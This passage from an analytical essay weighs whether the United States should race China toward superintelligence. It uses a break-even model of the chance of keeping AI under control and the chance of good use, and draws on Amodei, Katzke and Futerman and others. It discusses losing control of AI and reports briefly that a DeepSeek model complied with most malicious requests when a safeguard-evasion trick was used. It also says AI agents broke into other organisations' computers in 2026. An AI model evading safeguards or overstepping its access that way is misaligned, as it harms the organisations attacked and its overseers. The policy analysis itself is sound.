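| The rival would keep control only 50% of the time | 53% (our side's control) |

If the two sides would use AI equally well, it doesn't matter who wins, so racing isn't worth any reduction in the chance of keeping AI under control. Even if the rival were certain to misuse AI, a race that cut that chance to 40% would do more harm than good.

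The example assumes the rival doesn't respond. If it speeds up too, our side's chance of winning may fall back to 50%, while the damage to safety remains. With a 60% chance of control, the chance of a good outcome is then 36%, which is worse than the 42% from pacing.

The rival has every reason to respond, because a Chinese official can make the same argument with the sides reversed. Suppose each government thinks it would use AI well 80% of the time and its rival would do so 40% of the time. Suppose also that a race by either of them lowers the winner's chance of control to 60%. Each government would then estimate these chances of a good outcome:

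| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Our side paces | 42% | 29% |
| Our side races | 43% | 36% |

As with the two shops that open on Sundays, racing looks better to each government whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 36% instead of 42%.

If a race lowers control to 55%, racing alone gives only 40%. Neither government would then want to race unless it expected the other to. In this example, self-interested governments can therefore avoid a race by trusting each other only if racing would lower control below the 58% threshold.

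The test also leaves out the harm done by delay. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, accepts that governments should prepare the option of slowing AI but warns them not to use it lightly. Counting the harm of delay would make racing look better, especially to someone who thinks the danger is small.

### American and Chinese positions

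On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted some regulation without giving details, and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings. He also suggested that winning would help to deal with AI's risks. If he is right, the fifth premise is easy to satisfy, because moving faster would make AI safer.

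Trump's view has support in his administration and beyond. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that June, Feith (2026) praised the administration for recognising that America "must win the AI race with China".

Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, but he also wants democracies to slow down, by no more than their lead over China. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. He adds that even if those projects kept control of their AI, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

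He also wants to widen the American lead, and he believes his measures could do so over the next three to five years. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists these measures, which include restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping smuggling and preventing the theft of model weights. In May, Anthropic estimated in its policy paper that the gain could be a lead of 12 to 24 months.

The size of the lead matters because Amodei hopes pacing will provide an extra year or two for safety work. Recent estimates put the best Chinese models six or seven months behind, so slowing down by a year or two without falling behind would require the larger lead that Anthropic hopes to create.

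ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he could worry about races and still support export controls. He answered that the two weren't really opposed, because he was worried about the United States and China being equally matched. Anthropic's paper adds that in a close race, governments too would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The 2013 model supports the case for a larger lead, but in that model the leader's safety also depends on enmity. If chip controls increased both the lead and China's enmity by half, the leader could take no more safety precautions than before.

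#### What Beijing says

China's government reacted to Amodei's essay with hostility. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. The Commerce Ministry rejected American complaints about distillation and accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry.

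China had already made this complaint in February 2025. After Vice President JD Vance criticised authoritarian uses of AI in a speech in Paris, Guo said that Beijing opposed "drawing ideological lines", according to The Nation's *China urges against drawing 'ideological lines' in AI development*. He presented China as a supporter of open-source technology that helps developing countries. President Xi Jinping has since called for a global framework for governing AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for work to start sooner on a system for managing AI's security risks.

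These statements contain no Chinese version of "whoever wins AI wins". They are weak evidence about China's aims, since a country that is behind gains from openness and cooperation whatever it plans to do later. Still, American advocates of racing have little direct evidence that China seeks to dominate through AI. In 2025, Mateusz found that the Chinese Communist Party had not stated clear views on seeking an AI that would let it dominate the world. AI seemed to be one of the party's many priorities, and the party seemed most interested in specific applications. He also cited the journalist Garrison Lovely, who complained that the congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI gave no evidence that China intended to build such a system.

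Anthropic replies that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips and is highly motivated to lead. That is good evidence that China wants a leading AI industry, but many countries want leading industries without trying to rule the world. If the first premise is false today, an American crash programme might make it true by persuading China to start its own.

### Why winning might defeat its own purpose

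In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the main assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence but argue that these assumptions count against racing. They say the race makes sense only if the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and governments are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. But under those conditions, rivals would see an American project as a threat to their own survival.

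They would have the strongest reason to act before the project succeeded. China or Russia might attack American data centres and chip factories with hackers or conventional weapons, in the hope that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, and a problem with each:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they wouldn't be racing to build it, and the United States would have nobody to beat.
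- It might keep the project secret. But rivals could notice the construction, the use of electricity or the movements of researchers.
- Its rivals might think they could win. But then the race would be close, and nobody would have time to spare for safety.

If rivals can steal the AI, the American lead disappears, but security good enough to stop them gives them more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would probably encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons.

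Public statements by American advocates could add to the fear. In a 2024 essay, Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. Katzke and Futerman argue that such language gives China and Russia a clear reason to worry.

Their argument about control weakens the case for racing even more. An AI that could defeat every army and every other AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, because otherwise rivals could keep up or intervene. But fast improvement leaves very little time to develop ways of controlling the AI. So the more decisive the prize, the lower *c* is likely to be, and anyone using the break-even test can't safely assume both a huge prize and a small loss of control.

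The trap applies to people who expect a sudden, decisive victory. It applies much less to someone who wants only a modest lead, and Katzke and Futerman don't object to the United States keeping a general technological advantage over China. Anthropic might claim this exemption, because its paper describes a continuing contest and says the word "race" falsely suggests a finish line. But in the same paper, Anthropic expects the leader's advantage in computing power to compound into a durable lead in AI. China could easily, and perhaps correctly, see that plan as a race to dominate it.

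#### A dilemma of trust

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would race only if it expected the other to. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for each country if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. (Their printed table matches their text only if the second number in each cell belongs to the player named at the start of the row.)

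With these payoffs, a country does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will hold back too. They therefore argue that verification could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

The result depends on how much a country could gain by racing alone, which Katzke and Futerman set at only a fifth of the value of mutual restraint. The break-even example is less reassuring. If a race lowers control from 70% to 55%, a government should hold back only if it is at least 73% sure that its rival will. If a race lowers control to 40%, the government needs to be only 27% sure. Governments need less trust in their rivals when they fear the race itself more, so good evidence about the danger could partly replace inspections.

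Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational government builds superintelligence despite the risk. The United States is close to finishing and believes it has a 90% chance of keeping control. It thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will finish instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It builds superintelligence because it prefers a 10% chance of disaster to a 20% chance.

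An agreement would change the answer if it brought the chance of a secret Chinese success below 10%. A different view of the stakes might change it too. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

### Whether rivals could check on each other

Political scientists who study arms control have found that inspections detailed enough to catch cheating can also reveal military secrets. Treaties work best for weapons that are easy to tell apart from civilian technology and have little to do with the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, since it would need enormous data centres that other countries could see from space. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips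 could provide further evidence.

Aditya Sinha, a columnist for The New Indian Express, is much less hopeful. He points out that the 1963 test-ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, because countries couldn't detect underground tests from a distance. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites can count. Satellites can't measure how fast an AI is improving itself, and a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

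Sinha's objection has become stronger since Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024. Companies now use the models they sell to help build the next ones, so the work that most needs watching can take place alongside ordinary business. A limit on the total number of chips would be easier to check, but it would also restrict useful civilian AI. Evaluators inside the companies could see much more, but neither China nor the United States is likely to give the other's inspectors an employee's access to its laboratories.

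According to Kumari, Amodei thinks an agreement with China needs either strong verification or terms so limited that cheating couldn't give either side an existential military advantage. He describes options ranging from banning particular dangerous uses of AI to limiting the overall rate of progress. He considers limiting progress much harder because the temptation to cheat could be enormous.

Without verification, a side that holds back may be the only one to do so. In the break-even example with control at 60%, the chance of a good outcome is 36% if both race but only 29% if our side paces while the rival races, because our side loses most of its chance of winning and the rival's haste still makes an accident more likely. This is the strongest reason to reject a long pause by one country, but a weak reason to reject talks, which give up little, or a slowdown that uses up only part of a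 lead.

Before American and Chinese officials met in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, another think tank, made the case for talks. It didn't expect a treaty, but wanted the two sides to share their worries about losing control of AI and begin discussing how to moderate the pace of its development. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, says that if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to chips, officials in Beijing may reasonably ask what that cooperation would consist of.

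### What the lead is worth

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He objects to the second premise because he thinks Amodei asserts that a Chinese lead would be disastrous without showing how a better model would lead to military domination. He points out that China might have the best robots and the most automated factories while the United States had the best models. Like Fearon, he says military power also depends on factories, materials and trained people.

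He suggests asking what one side could do that the other couldn't stop, and how reliably and for how long it could do it. A higher position on a leaderboard might not matter, but China's lead plainly would if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure with software that the United States could neither detect nor block.

Anthropic gives an example that meets at least part of this demand. Its Mythos Preview model could find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one for defence. Anthropic also expects that a government could put some new military capabilities into use within weeks. That makes even a lead of a few months worth having. None of this shows that such a lead would last, or that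 whoever held it could use it to rule other countries, so Bauschard's doubts on those points still stand.

Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei fears AI that escapes human control when he discusses safety, but treats the same AI as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. The criticism is only partly fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes mentions both dangers. But anyone who argues from the military danger has to assume that *c* is fairly high, which gives them less reason to want a slowdown. Someone who thinks *c* is low should worry less about which country wins.

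Like Katzke and Futerman, Bauschard fears that a large lead could provoke an attack. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed that American companies were close to AGI.

### Whether our side would use it better

The whole gain from racing depends on the gap between the two sides' values of *g*. A forecaster needs evidence about both sides to estimate this gap, and evidence that one side is bad doesn't show that the other is good.

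The most direct evidence is how each government already treats people under its control. Anthropic's paper describes how Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people in Xinjiang, and says the government uses AI to censor speech. A government that does these things with today's technology would probably do more of them with better technology, which is a serious reason to expect a low *g* from the Chinese state.

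How the United States and China treat foreigners matters too, because most people live in neither country. The United States didn't conquer the world while it alone had the atomic bomb, but it has since fought several wars to change or protect other countries' governments. Sinha notes that India is in third place and that every measure designed to slow China would also slow everyone else behind the leader. An Indian or a Brazilian might reasonably prefer an American victory to a Chinese one and still think neither country would give them much say.

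Anthropic also cites the safety records of Chinese companies. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. When the US testing centre CAISI used a common trick to get around models' safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers did less to prevent misuse by customers, but they are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do with an AI of its own. Anthropic, which chose to emphasise them, competes with DeepSeek. American developers had safety failures too, as their agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026.

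Clark's claim that AI reflects its society does not distinguish a model's values from its owner's. A developer can train a model to praise democracy and still give it to someone who wants to end elections. The owner's values matter more if the model obeys its owner.

The best reason to expect a higher *g* from a democracy is its institutions. Voters, courts and newspapers can stop a leader who starts to misuse AI, even if he had good intentions when he took office. But the evidence for this comes from a world in which leaders need other people's cooperation. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI that gave one country power over all others would also give the few people in charge of the AI power over their fellow citizens. Democracy would then depend on those people's goodwill, or on an AI that refused illegal orders. A country's past is therefore least reliable as a guide to how it would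 act if it won the race.

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was a small test of the third premise. According to a transcript published by The Singju Post, Amodei told an interviewer that Anthropic would supply its models to every branch of government, but only within "red lines" it had set. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk. Supporters of the premise can point out that an American company could refuse its government and argue its case in public. Critics can reply that the government punished the company for trying to limit how officials used AI.

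A race could also make our side worse. Katzke and Futerman argue that a racing government would have to build superintelligence quickly, in secret and without consulting the public. Legislators would have little time to decide who should command the AI or what orders it should refuse. Officials could dismiss objections as help for the enemy, and the people who won would have spent years learning to work without oversight.

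In the break-even example, suppose racing lowers our side's chance of using AI well from 80% to 65%. Even if racing did no damage to control, and our side won more often, the chance of a good outcome would be 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.4), or 42%, the same as with pacing.
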